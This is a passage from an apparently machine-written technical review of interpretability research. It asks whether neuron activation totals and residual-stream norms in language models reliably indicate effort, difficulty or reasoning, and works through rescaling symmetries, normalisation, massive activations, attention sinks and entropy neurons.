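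They ignored the up-projection because multiplication can be regrouped. The up-projection can be treated as part of the neuron's output weights, which leaves the gate as the only activation. The algebra is correct, but these combined output weights change with every token. When the up-projection is near zero, as for neuron 3, an "active" neuron adds almost nothing.

A difference of 0.2 percentage points is also hard to interpret when the threshold is zero. A gate input that moves from 0.01 to −0.01 turns a neuron from active to inactive, although its SiLU output only moves from 0.005 to −0.005. Fewer active neurons also don't always go with better answers. In Mu and colleagues' results, additional text in the same language as the input could also improve performance, but the share of active neurons went up. Differences between models are much larger than any of these effects. On another task,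 the same rule found only 4.4% of neurons active in Bloomz-176B. The share in Qwen-14B was almost seven times as large, but that doesn't mean Qwen-14B was trying almost seven times as hard.

Their better evidence for concentration comes from which neurons were active. With translations in the prompt, the most frequently active 1% of neurons became active more often, and rarely used neurons less often. A total across neurons would not show this change. The change would count as focus only if the frequently used neurons are the ones that matter for translation.

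Many engineering papers also use the gate to decide which neurons are active, mainly for speed. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) explains that the product contains information from both branches, but that the model must do the multiplications for both before the product is available. The gate value is available earlier, so software can use it to skip work, but this doesn't make it a better measure of activity.

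Some published sparsity figures are chosen in advance rather than discovered by measurement. *Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method called CATS, in which the user chooses a sparsity level such as 50%. CATS then records activations on up to 500 samples of training data and sets the threshold at the matching percentile, so at 50%, about half of the values on those samples fall below it whatever the model is doing. A different share on new text could still be informative, but only as a comparison with the text used to set the threshold.

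### How many neurons a model needs

A less arbitrary approach is to call neurons inactive if the model performs as well without them. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) did this for three families of gated models in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. For each token, they kept just enough of a vector's largest entries to make up a fraction p of its sum of absolute values, and set the rest to zero. They lowered p until the model lost more than 1% of its original accuracy. Critical sparsity is their term for the largest share of entries they could remove before that point.

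The absolute activations of the five invented neurons add up to about 14.4. Neurons 1 and 2 make up 13.4 of this, so a p of 0.9 keeps those two and removes the other three. The same p keeps neurons 1, 3 and 4 when applied to the SiLU outputs.

The table gives critical sparsity for some of the pretrained models, averaged over nine benchmarks.

| Model | SiLU or GELU output | Up-projection | Product |
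|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 31% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 43% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 23% | 33% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 42% | 74% |

In all of these models, Szatkowski and colleagues could remove more of the products than of the gate values. They also found that the gate was no better than the block's raw input for deciding what to remove, except perhaps in the largest models. These results favour using the product to count active neurons in a gated model.

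Half of the products in Llama 3.1 8B can be removed with hardly any loss, provided they are the smallest half. This is also good evidence that the size of an activation is related to its importance.

It is less clear whether the number of neurons a model needs reflects difficulty. Critical sparsity tended to be higher on benchmarks where the model was more accurate, which fits the idea that easier tasks need fewer neurons, but Szatkowski and colleagues saw no clear trend. In LLaDA-8B, which generates text by gradually filling in masked words, critical sparsity was 51% on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, but 83% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Part of such a gap may come from the test itself. If the model's two candidate answers are almost equally probable, removing a few neurons can change its choice, even if the model used no more neurons to answer than it does on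 other tests.

Instruction tuning also changed critical sparsity, raising it from 74% to 84% in Gemma 3 27B and lowering it from 71% to 60% in Qwen2.5 3B. In a version of Qwen3-4B that writes out its reasoning, removing more activations tended to make the answers longer. Because the model then processed more tokens, the number of neurons it used could fall per token but rise over the whole answer.

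Critical sparsity describes a model's performance on a whole benchmark, so it can't be measured on a single prompt. One could fix p and count how many neurons each prompt needs to reach it, but that count still depends on the size of the activations, which is also a problematic measure.

### The same model with different activations

Take one neuron in a SwiGLU block, multiply its row of W_u by a number c, and divide its column of W_d by c. The up-projection becomes c times as large, and so does the activation h. The neuron's contribution to the residual stream is

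(c h) × (w_d / c) = h w_d,

where w_d is its original output column. The contribution is the same for every input, so the model's outputs are the same too. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, derives this for each neuron separately, so every neuron in the model can have its own c.

This can reverse a comparison between two prompts. Suppose a layer's two neurons have activations of 1 and 3 on prompt A, and 2 and 1 on prompt B.

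| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, original model | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Prompt B, original model | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Prompt A, neuron 1 scaled by 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Prompt B, neuron 1 scaled by 4 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Prompt A has the larger total in the original model, but prompt B has the larger total in the rescaled model. The ordering by L2 norm also reverses. Both models give the same answer to every prompt, so if a larger total meant more effort, they would be working harder on different prompts while behaving identically.

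Some comparisons between prompts hold however the neurons are rescaled. If a neuron's activation is twice as large on prompt B as on prompt A, it stays twice as large at any scale. Rescaling also can't change which prompt has the larger total if every neuron's absolute activation is at least as large on that prompt as on the other. But if one neuron's is larger on A and another's is larger on B, scaling up the right neuron can give either prompt the larger total. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, so it is very unlikely that the same prompt would have the larger absolute activation for all of them.

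The factor c can also be negative. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) states the rule for any nonzero factors, and Gerstner and Schütze point out the case of −1. Flipping the signs of a neuron's up-projection weights and output weights turns an activation of 5 into −5 and leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. A rule that counts a neuron as active when the product is above zero would then count it as inactive on exactly the inputs where it was active before. Using absolute values avoids this problem.

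*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) explains that the gate weights can't be rescaled this way without changing what the block computes, because SiLU's output is not proportional to its input. For example, SiLU(2) is 1.76, but twice SiLU(1) is 1.46. Counts based on the gate, like those of Mu and colleagues, are therefore the same in every rescaled copy, but because they leave out the up-projection, they also include neurons that contribute almost nothing. In older ReLU blocks, one can rescale a neuron by any positive factor but not a negative one, so the number of nonzero activations stays the same. GELU blocks without a gate don't allow rescaling at all.

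According to *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026), the neurons of a SwiGLU block can be reordered without changing its output, but they can't be rotated into mixtures the way the coordinates of the residual stream can. This is a point in favour of counting neurons, since they are at least definite units of the model.

### Does training choose the scale?

One could object that the rescaled copies are hypothetical, since training produces one particular set of weights. This is a good objection, and there are specific reasons to expect training to produce some scales more often than others.

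Weight decay, which most training runs include, pulls weights towards zero. *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (2024) shows that, among all rescaled versions of a neuron, the sum of squared weights is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. If a neuron's row of W_u has length 4 and its column of W_d has length 1, the squares add up to 17. Halving the row and doubling the column gives both a length of 2, which reduces the sum to 8.

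*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) finds that random variation between training batches also pushes paired weights towards equal norms, though not exactly to them. Without weight decay or this variation, and with very small training steps, the difference between the squared norms would stay constant, so the scale would depend on the random initial weights. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight, so these results may carry over only roughly.

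Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, tested whether scale affects training. Kim paused the training of a model with 123.8 million parameters, rescaled its paired matrices, and resumed. The rescaling barely changed the model's error at the restart, but its final perplexity was 3.78 higher than that of an unaltered copy. Restoring the balance during the resumed training reduced the difference to less than 0.02. Scale therefore affects how a model learns, but it still doesn't affect the answers of a finished model, and a finished model is what someone reading effort from activations is trying to interpret.

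Trained models may be close to balance. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim measured pairs of matrices in eight public models and found that balancing each pair would take a scaling factor between 0.837 and 1.077. These figures are for whole matrices, so individual neurons could be further from balance.

Published models also don't always keep the scales that training gave them. Kim notes that some compression methods deliberately move scale from the activations into the weights before rounding. Two researchers who download different versions of the same model could therefore get different activation totals, even though the versions produce nearly identical outputs. Kim shows a similar problem with a related measure, the size of gradients, which engineers use to decide which attention heads to remove. Two rescaled versions of one small language model made identical predictions, but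 their gradient sizes led to different choices of heads in 4 of 22 cases. After removal, one version classified film reviews with 94.84% accuracy and the other with 50.92%, which is about chance.

If training leads neurons to similar scales, a total of activations computed with a model's original weights is a reproducible measurement. This may be why Szatkowski and colleagues could remove small activations with so little loss in performance. But training still doesn't determine the sign, because multiplying by −1 leaves the length of every weight vector unchanged, so weight decay treats both signs equally. Similar scales also don't make equal activations equally important. If two balanced neurons both have an activation of 3, and their output columns have lengths 0.5 and 2, they add vectors of length 1.5 and 6 to the residual stream.

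Anyone who sums activations in a gated model can correct both problems by multiplying each neuron's absolute activation by the length of its output column, which takes almost no extra computation. The product is the length of the vector that the neuron adds, so any factor c cancels, including a negative one. In the example with two prompts, suppose both output columns originally had length 1. After the rescaling, neuron 1's column has length ¼, so the total is 4 × ¼ + 3 = 4 for prompt A and 8 × ¼ + 1 = 3 for prompt B, as in the original model.

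The corrected total still doesn't account for direction, so two neurons that cancel each other out both count in full. Finding out which neurons affect the answer requires changing them and observing the result.

### Strengthening and removing

Large activations can also have opposite effects on information already in the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze studied this in twelve gated models by comparing the directions a neuron responds to with the direction it adds. They calculated the cosine between each neuron's row of W_u and its column of W_d. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

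When the gate is open, a neuron with a clearly positive cosine strengthens the direction it responds to, which Gerstner and Schütze call enrichment, while one with a clearly negative cosine weakens that direction, which they call depletion. In all twelve models, the median cosine was positive in the early-middle layers and negative towards the end. In Llama 3.2 3B, about a quarter of all neurons added a direction close to one they responded to, or its opposite, and in some early-middle layers the share reached half. More than 80% of these neurons strengthened a direction only when the gate responded to a different one.

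So a high total in an early layer probably reflects a good deal of strengthening, while the same total in a late layer may reflect more removal. Both operations could be called work, but a total summed across layers doesn't show which one increased.

The gate and the up-projection often respond to the same thing in different ways. In most neurons their weight vectors are nearly at right angles, yet both can overlap with a third direction. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron with these weights has a strong positive activation for only a quarter of the possible input directions, whereas its gate is open for half of them. A count based on the gate alone would therefore include many inputs that fail the second check.

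Gerstner and Schütze made these classifications from the weights alone, using a cosine cut-off of 0.5, which they acknowledge is fairly permissive. They had not yet tested the proposed roles by removing neurons, and they chose their example neurons partly for being easy to interpret. But the change from strengthening to removal appeared in all twelve models, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model.

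It does not seem to hold for older designs. In GPT-2, which uses GELU without a gate, earlier research found depletion neurons mostly in the earlier layers. Moghadasi and Ghaderi measured "processing intensity" in GPT-2, among other models, so even a reliable pattern in its activation totals might not appear in a current gated model.

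## What the size of the residual stream reflects

Rescaling a neuron changes its activation but not the vector it adds to the residual stream, so the L2 norm of the stream at a given token and layer stays the same, unlike the total activation across neurons. Computing the norm also requires no threshold. But most current models normalize the stream's length each time they use it, so a large norm affects the computation less directly than one might expect.

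### How normalisation removes scale

Modern language models predominantly use a design called pre-norm, according to *DepthBench* (2026). Each block, whether attention or feed-forward, takes a normalised copy of the stream as its input and adds its output to the original. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the stream after i blocks as a sum:

h_(i+1) = h_1 + F_1(N(h_1)) + F_2(N(h_2)) + … + F_i(N(h_i)).

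Here h_1 is the token's starting vector, F_j is the computation in block j, and N is the normalisation. Recent models mostly use RMSNorm,

N(h) = √d × h / ‖h‖,

where d is the number of entries in h and ‖h‖ is its L2 norm. The result always has length √d. Models also multiply each entry by a learned scale, but one can fold these scales into the next weight matrix. GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the entries before dividing.

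If h becomes c times as long, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow by a factor of c, so N(ch) = N(h). States that point in the same direction therefore give the next block the same input, and it computes the same output u. The length of h matters only when the model adds u to the stream. If u is at right angles to h, adding it turns the stream by an angle whose tangent is ‖u‖ / ‖h‖, so the same output turns a longer stream less.

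The table shows this for a stream with two entries.

| | Short stream | Long stream |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the block | (3, 4) | (30, 40) |
| L2 norm | 5 | 50 |
| Normalised copy | (0.85, 1.13) | (0.85, 1.13) |
| Output of the block | (−4, 3) | (−4, 3) |
| Stream after the block | (−1, 7) | (26, 43) |
| Change of direction | 45° | 5.7° |
| Next normalised copy | (−0.20, 1.40) | (0.73, 1.21) |

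The same block output changes a short residual stream substantially but barely affects a long one. A large norm in the middle of a model therefore means that the remaining layers have less influence on that token, unless they write larger outputs. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that a block can't adjust for this token by token, because normalisation has removed the stream's length from its input. It can match the size of its output to the stream's length only on average.

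Attention also uses normalised copies of the other tokens, so one token's norm has no direct effect on the rest of the text. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) describes the size of the stream as "close to free in the forward direction". Size matters more during training, because a larger norm weakens the gradients that pass back through the normalisation.

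The overall scale of the stream is also arbitrary. Doubling the weights that produce the starting vectors and each block's output doubles the length of every state, but the normalised copies and the predictions stay the same. A norm of 100 in one model and 50 in another therefore doesn't show that the first is doing more. Comparisons within one model are safer, since a prompt whose norm is 20% above another's stays 20% above it at any scale.

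### Growth with depth

The norm of the residual stream usually grows from layer to layer, for reasons that have little to do with the text. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple argument for this. If every block adds an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length after L blocks is L, so the norm is about √L, or about 8 after 64 blocks. The norm would stay constant only if later blocks kept cancelling part of what is already in the stream.

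Heimersheim and Turner (2023) measured faster growth than this in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*. Turner ran dozens of prompts through GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, and found that the norm rose by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. Most of the other models they tried also had long stretches of exponential growth, though the norm fell in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

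To find out whether the growth depended on the text, Heimersheim and Turner fed random vectors of a fixed size into the feed-forward blocks. Between layers 30 and 43, the outputs grew at the same rate as on real text. This suggests that much of the growth is built into the weights, although the random vectors produced much larger outputs than real text did. Their favoured explanation, which they present as a guess, is that normalisation makes it hard for a model to cancel old information precisely but easy to outweigh it by writing new information 4.5% larger.

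The residual stream also grows with depth in newer models. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran ten school mathematics problems through Llama 3.1 70B and found that the stream grew rapidly, while the blocks' outputs grew more slowly. Each layer's contribution relative to the stream dropped sharply around the middle of the model and recovered only in the last few layers.

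In the second half of the model, the layers' outputs also tended to point in the same direction as the stream, which strengthens what is already there. Gerstner and Schütze found that late neurons tend to weaken the directions they respond to. Both results can be true, because Gerstner and Schütze compared a single neuron's input and output weights, while Csordás and colleagues compared the output of a whole layer with the stream.

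Model designers can change the growth considerably. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes dividing the stream by the square root of the number of blocks so far, which should keep its typical entry about the same size at every depth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes a method that increases the growth instead. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, it left the stream with 4 times the variance of one standard design and 94 times that of another, so its norms were roughly 2 and 10 times as large. Figliolia and Millidge built a model that stores length separately from direction, and their standard models reached norms up to 120 times larger than that model's. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes another recent design, which replaces the plain sum with a weighted choice among earlier layers' outputs.

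Comparisons of residual stream norms between prompts should use the same model and layer. An average over all layers mostly reflects the late layers, because their norms are the largest.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

A few entries of the residual stream can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an activation massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. They ran 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens through several models to find where these activations occur. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur only in entries 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In one example, the largest activation was 2,622 and the median was 0.2.

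One such entry can dominate an L2 norm. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 entries per token, and only about a tenth of the values in the example exceeded 0.6. If all of an ordinary token's entries were 0.6, its norm would be about 38. If the first token has a norm of 2,600 and every other token has a norm of 40, the average norm is 91 for a 50-token prompt and 53 for a 200-token one. The shorter prompt looks far more active, although its ordinary tokens have the same norm.

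These values hardly depend on the text. Across the 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Sun and colleagues tested what they do by changing them at the layer where they first appear:

| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% |

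The model needs these activations, but it works just as well if they are the same for every text. They therefore add a great deal to the norm but account for almost none of the differences in what the model is doing. Leaving out the affected tokens is safer than subtracting the activations' average, because the variation that remains after subtraction, 141, is still several times an ordinary token's norm.

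Massive activations are closely tied to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention despite having little relevant content. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so some tokens receive weight even when none are relevant. Sun and colleagues found that after massive activations appeared in LLaMA2-7B, attention in later layers concentrated on the tokens that had them. They also trained a small GPT-2 with extra learned vectors that could absorb unneeded attention. It performed as well as the standard model and had no massive activations.

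*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that in seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first in the prompt, whatever they meant. Its explanation is that the first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same transformation to it in every prompt. This pushes the token towards a direction that an early feed-forward block greatly amplifies. A late block then removes the massive activations before the final prediction by adding values of the opposite sign.

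Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute this account's assumption that SiLU, the function in the gate, barely changes its input for these tokens. They found this to be approximately true in only one of six models. In all six, a single entry of the block's normalised input controlled whether the spike appeared. They showed this in LLaMA-3.2-1B using sequences of five randomly chosen tokens. The first token still produced massive activations even though the text was meaningless, so it would be strange to attribute those norms to effort.

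The size of the spikes also depends on how a model is trained. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports experiments on models with 7 billion parameters, trained from scratch with one setting changed at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Model | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
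| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Bounded function instead of normalisation | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Pre-norm without weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| Pre-norm with twice the training text | 1,848 | 63.3% | 9.5 |

The largest activation varied by a factor of 80 across models with only small differences in perplexity. The model with the best predictions had a spike half the size of the standard model's. McClendon and colleagues found that the location of the spikes is also partly random. Three copies of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds had no overlap in their three largest entries at the sink token.

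Researchers disagree about whether massive activations cause attention sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that they do, because sinks appear in the layers after the first token's norm jumps. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

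The models trained with other normalisations show that sinks can exist without large spikes. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, found a similar result when they gradually removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models during further training. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm fell from a peak of about 3,600 to between 300 and 500, but the share of attention heads with a sink fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. Massive activations probably help to produce sinks in standard models, but a model trained differently can produce sinks in another way.

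### Rotating the residual stream

Massive activations stand out partly because of the coordinates in which software stores the stream. Let Q be a rotation. Since ‖Qh‖ = ‖h‖, RMSNorm gives N(Qh) = Q N(h). One can therefore rotate every starting vector and every block's output, and put the reverse rotation into the matrices that take the stream as input. Each block then computes

W Q⁻¹ N(Qh) = W Q⁻¹ Q N(h) = W N(h),

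which is what it computed before. If the final output matrix includes the reverse rotation too, the model's predictions don't change. This works only after folding the learned scales into the weights, because they apply to individual coordinates.

Engineers use this to compress models. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) stores activations in 4 bits, which is difficult when a few values are enormous, so it rotates the stream to spread each large value over many coordinates. In the tenth layer of LLaMA2-7B, the rotation removed clear outliers from the input to the feed-forward block. The compressed LLaMA2-70B kept 99% of its accuracy on benchmarks, and rounding caused the small loss. *DFRot* (2024) points out that rotation, unlike the rescaling methods that Kim mentions, doesn't just move the outliers into the weights.

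Rotation can also reverse a comparison between two prompts. Suppose the stream is (3, 0, 0, 0) on prompt A and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) on prompt B. A rotation of the kind used in QuaRot turns each vector into the other. Both have an L2 norm of 3 before and after. But on prompt A the sum of absolute values rises from 3 to 6 and the number of entries above 1 rises from one to four, while on prompt B both measures fall by the same amounts. Prompt A has the sparser state before the rotation and might seem to produce more focus. After the rotation, prompt B has the sparser state, although the model gives the same answers.

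The next table compares three changes that leave a model's predictions the same: rotating the residual stream, multiplying it by a number c, and rescaling individual gated neurons.

| Measure | Rotating the stream | Scaling the stream by c | Rescaling neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the stream | Same | Multiplied by c | Same |
| Sum of absolute values in the stream | Changes | Multiplied by c | Same |
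| Count of stream entries above a threshold | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Share of squared size in the largest entries | Changes | Same | Same |
| Sum of absolute neuron activations | Same | Same | Changes |
| Ratio of two prompts' L2 norms | Same | Same | Same |
| Norm of a block's output divided by norm of the stream | Same | Same | Same |

Only the two ratios at the bottom stay the same under all three changes. This makes them better candidates for measuring processing, though they could still reflect a token's position or identity.

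The coordinates of a trained model are not completely arbitrary, since massive activations line up with particular ones. McClendon and colleagues discuss earlier research that traces this alignment to Adam, the training method from which AdamW was developed, because it sets a separate step size for each weight. Another group trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with a different method and didn't get the usual outliers. The coordinates may therefore reflect how a model was trained, but a finished model's predictions don't depend on them.

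### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last layer change the model's confidence by changing the residual stream's norm. After the last block, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Larger gaps between the logits make the prediction more confident.

As a simplified example, suppose the final state has two entries and the output matrix uses only the first. The model divides the state by its norm, and the logit gap between the two leading tokens is 5 times the first entry of the result. A state of (5, 0) has a norm of 5 and gives a gap of 5, so the leading token gets a probability of about 99%. If a neuron adds 12 to the second entry, the state becomes (5, 12) and its norm rises to 13. The first entry after division is then 5/13, which reduces the gap to 1.9. The same token still leads, but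 the larger norm has lowered its probability to 87%.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that real models contain neurons like this, called entropy neurons. Entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are. They selected six neurons in GPT-2 Small that had large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. These neurons write almost entirely into about a dozen directions, out of 768, that the output matrix maps to nearly zero.

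To test how the neurons work, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each one's activation with its average over 25,600 tokens of web text, once normally and once with the divisor in the final LayerNorm held fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect of the replacement, and for some most of it, so they must act largely through the norm. The team also found entropy neurons in larger models, including LLaMA2 7B.

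Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, which the model can predict by copying. One entropy neuron became much more active during the repeat. When they fixed its activation at its average from the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron seems to reduce overconfidence, which greatly increases a model's loss when a prediction is wrong. This matters for reading effort from the norm, because the neuron's increased activity adds to the norm on some of the easiest text a model processes.

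Later work supports the mechanism but limits how much it explains. After Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium, they found that the three strongest entropy neurons no longer had any effect. They also found that the model became overconfident, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53, but they suspect that other causes contributed. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller weights than other neurons, unlike those in GPT-2, so large weights are not a reliable way to identify them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, so these neurons probably don't explain why confidence differs between the two.

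### The case for the norm

The norm can still carry useful information, and there is reason to expect it to rise with confidence as well as fall. Training minimises cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. If there are two candidate tokens and the correct one's logit is higher by g, this equals log(1 + e^(−g)). Its slope with respect to g is −(1 − p), which is never quite zero, so widening the gap keeps lowering the loss when the next token is predictable.

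Because of the final normalisation, a model cannot widen the gap just by lengthening the whole stream. It has to increase the part of the stream that the output matrix uses, relative to the rest. In the example, the state (5, 12) gave a probability of 87%. If later blocks raise the first entry to 16, the gap rises to 4, the probability to 98%, and the norm from 13 to 20. This fits what Csordás and colleagues found in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, where layers strengthen existing features and refine the predicted probabilities.

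Useful processing might also lengthen the stream for a geometric reason. Adding a vector along the stream's current direction changes nothing after normalisation, so only the part of an added vector at right angles to the stream can alter the prediction. By Pythagoras's theorem, an addition at right angles always makes the stream longer. A token on which the blocks make many such additions could therefore have a larger norm. But a block can also write partly against the stream, which changes the stream's direction while making it shorter.

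In some designs, the size of the residual stream directly affects the model's confidence. Figliolia and Millidge's model uses its separately stored norm to control how sharp the predicted probabilities are. In Baroni and colleagues' models without LayerNorm, doubling the final state would roughly double the gaps between logits. A standard model has neither property, so researchers have to test whether its norm rises or falls with confidence.

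The norm may also reflect how common a token was in training. The few tokens that did not produce massive activations in first position were mainly rare characters from languages with little training text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that their starting vectors had hardly moved from their initial random values, probably because they seldom appeared in training. In this case, a small norm is a sign that the model learned little about a token.

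A researcher who wants to use the norm as a sign of confidence should compare it with the model's output probabilities, which are available from the same run. The norm would be most useful if it predicted something the probabilities don't, such as whether the model will finish a long answer correctly. The same comparison would help test the claim by Zhang and colleagues that the norm tracks reasoning intensity, since the model's confidence may also change while it reasons.

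## Studies linking activation size to difficulty and reasoning in language models

Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that the norm rises with reasoning. They had Qwen3 models answer the same problems with and without written reasoning, and found that hidden states had larger norms with it. In Qwen3-8B, the gap at layer 34 lasted throughout the response. In Qwen3-4B, the gap appeared across the layers and widened towards the final ones.

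However, the two kinds of response contain different words, and some words may simply have larger norms. At layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, many of the most prominent high-norm tokens were connecting words, such as "if", "so" and "but". Zhang and colleagues take these as signs that the model is directing its reasoning. But they weighted each word by its total norm over all occurrences, which favours common words. If "so" occurs 500 times with an average norm of 10, and "polynomial" occurs 50 times with an average norm of 20, "so" has the larger total (5,000 against 1,000) despite its smaller average norm. Comparing the norms of the same word in both kinds of response would be a better test.

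### Correlations with features and with uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues also compared the norm with the reasoning features from their SAEs. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rank everything in the same order, was between 0.84 and 0.88 in three Qwen3 models and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

They calculated these correlations across layers, and both norms and feature activations rise steeply in the last quarter of the network. If every token in a four-layer model had norms of 10, 20, 30 and 40 and feature activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the two would correlate perfectly, but neither would help to distinguish reasoning tokens from others. Norms tend to grow with depth whatever the text, so depth could account for much of the correlation. Another result from the same comparison is consistent with this. The entropy of predictions read out from intermediate layers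 correlated with the features at −0.62 to −0.72, as one would expect if predictions become more certain with depth while the features grow. Correlating norms with features across tokens within a single layer would remove the problem.

The second correlation is harder to attribute to depth, because it involves the entropy of the model's final prediction, which is the same for a given token at every layer. In the last quarter of layers, the norm correlated with this entropy at 0.52 to 0.67, so large norms seem to go with uncertainty. Earlier research had linked high-entropy tokens to points where several continuations compete, which often occur at important steps in reasoning.

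This does not fit well with one of Zhang and colleagues' explanations for large norms. They argue that tokens on which a correct answer depends need a sharper separation between the right continuation and the wrong ones, and that training produces this by lengthening the hidden state. Sharper separation would mean lower entropy. They also suggest that these tokens were hard to learn, which could explain why some uncertainty remains. Entropy neurons may be a simpler explanation, since they make a model less confident by increasing the norm. In either case, the norm may partly measure uncertainty.

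### What the theorem proves

Zhang and colleagues' theorem concerns the average hidden state over a whole response. They assume that the average for a direct answer is a base vector b, apart from a little noise, and that the average for a reasoned response is b + r, where r is the part due to reasoning. Its squared length is

‖b + r‖² = ‖b‖² + ‖r‖² + 2 b·r,

where b·r is zero if the two vectors are at right angles. They assume that this is nearly so, and Pythagoras's theorem then makes the reasoned response's average longer. The rest of the proof connects r to the SAE. If the features are nearly at right angles to one another, the activations of the reasoning features add up to between ‖r‖ and √k ‖r‖, where k is the number active at once. With 25 active features, the upper limit is five times the lower one.

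To check the assumptions, they measured these vectors in the last quarter of layers, using Qwen3-4B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The base vector b had a length of about 186, the reasoning vector r had a length of about 117, and the cosine between them was 0.057. By the formula, b + r has a length of about 225, which is 21% more than b. With a cosine of −0.4, the length would have been about 176, so reasoning would have shortened the average state.

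The norm therefore rises because b and r are at right angles, so the right angle isn't independent evidence for the theorem's conclusion. Once the lengths of b and r are known, measuring the angle between them is equivalent to measuring how much longer b + r is than b. The algebra also isn't specific to reasoning, because r is the difference between two averages. If the average state for poems differed from the average for recipes by a vector at right angles to the recipe average, the same proof would imply that the norm measures how poetic a text is.

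The theorem is also about the norm of an average state, while most of the experiments use the norms of individual states. The states (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have a norm of 5, but their average, (3, 0), has a norm of 3. A response whose states point in similar directions can therefore have an average with a larger norm than that of a more varied response, even if every individual state has the same norm.

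Errors in the SAE weaken the guarantee further. Zhang and colleagues report an average reconstruction error of 8.7%. If this is a share of the state's length, the theorem's worst-case allowance for the error is about 16,800 in squared length, which exceeds the gap of about 16,100 between the two averages, so the lower bound guarantees nothing. Real errors may be much smaller than the worst case, so the relationship could still hold, but the evidence for it has to come from the measurements.

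### Shrinking the largest states

Zhang and colleagues also scaled down the hidden states of tokens whose norms were unusually large for their layer, multiplying them by 0.1 in the last quarter of layers. As a control, they did the same to an equal share of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-14B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

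| Share of tokens shrunk in each layer | GSM8K, largest norms | GSM8K, random | GPQA, largest norms | GPQA, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| 0.5% | 92.3% | 95.1% | 28.8% | 53.3% |
| 1% | 86.1% | 90.3% | 11.4% | 46.8% |
| 5% | 33.6% | 61.3% | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

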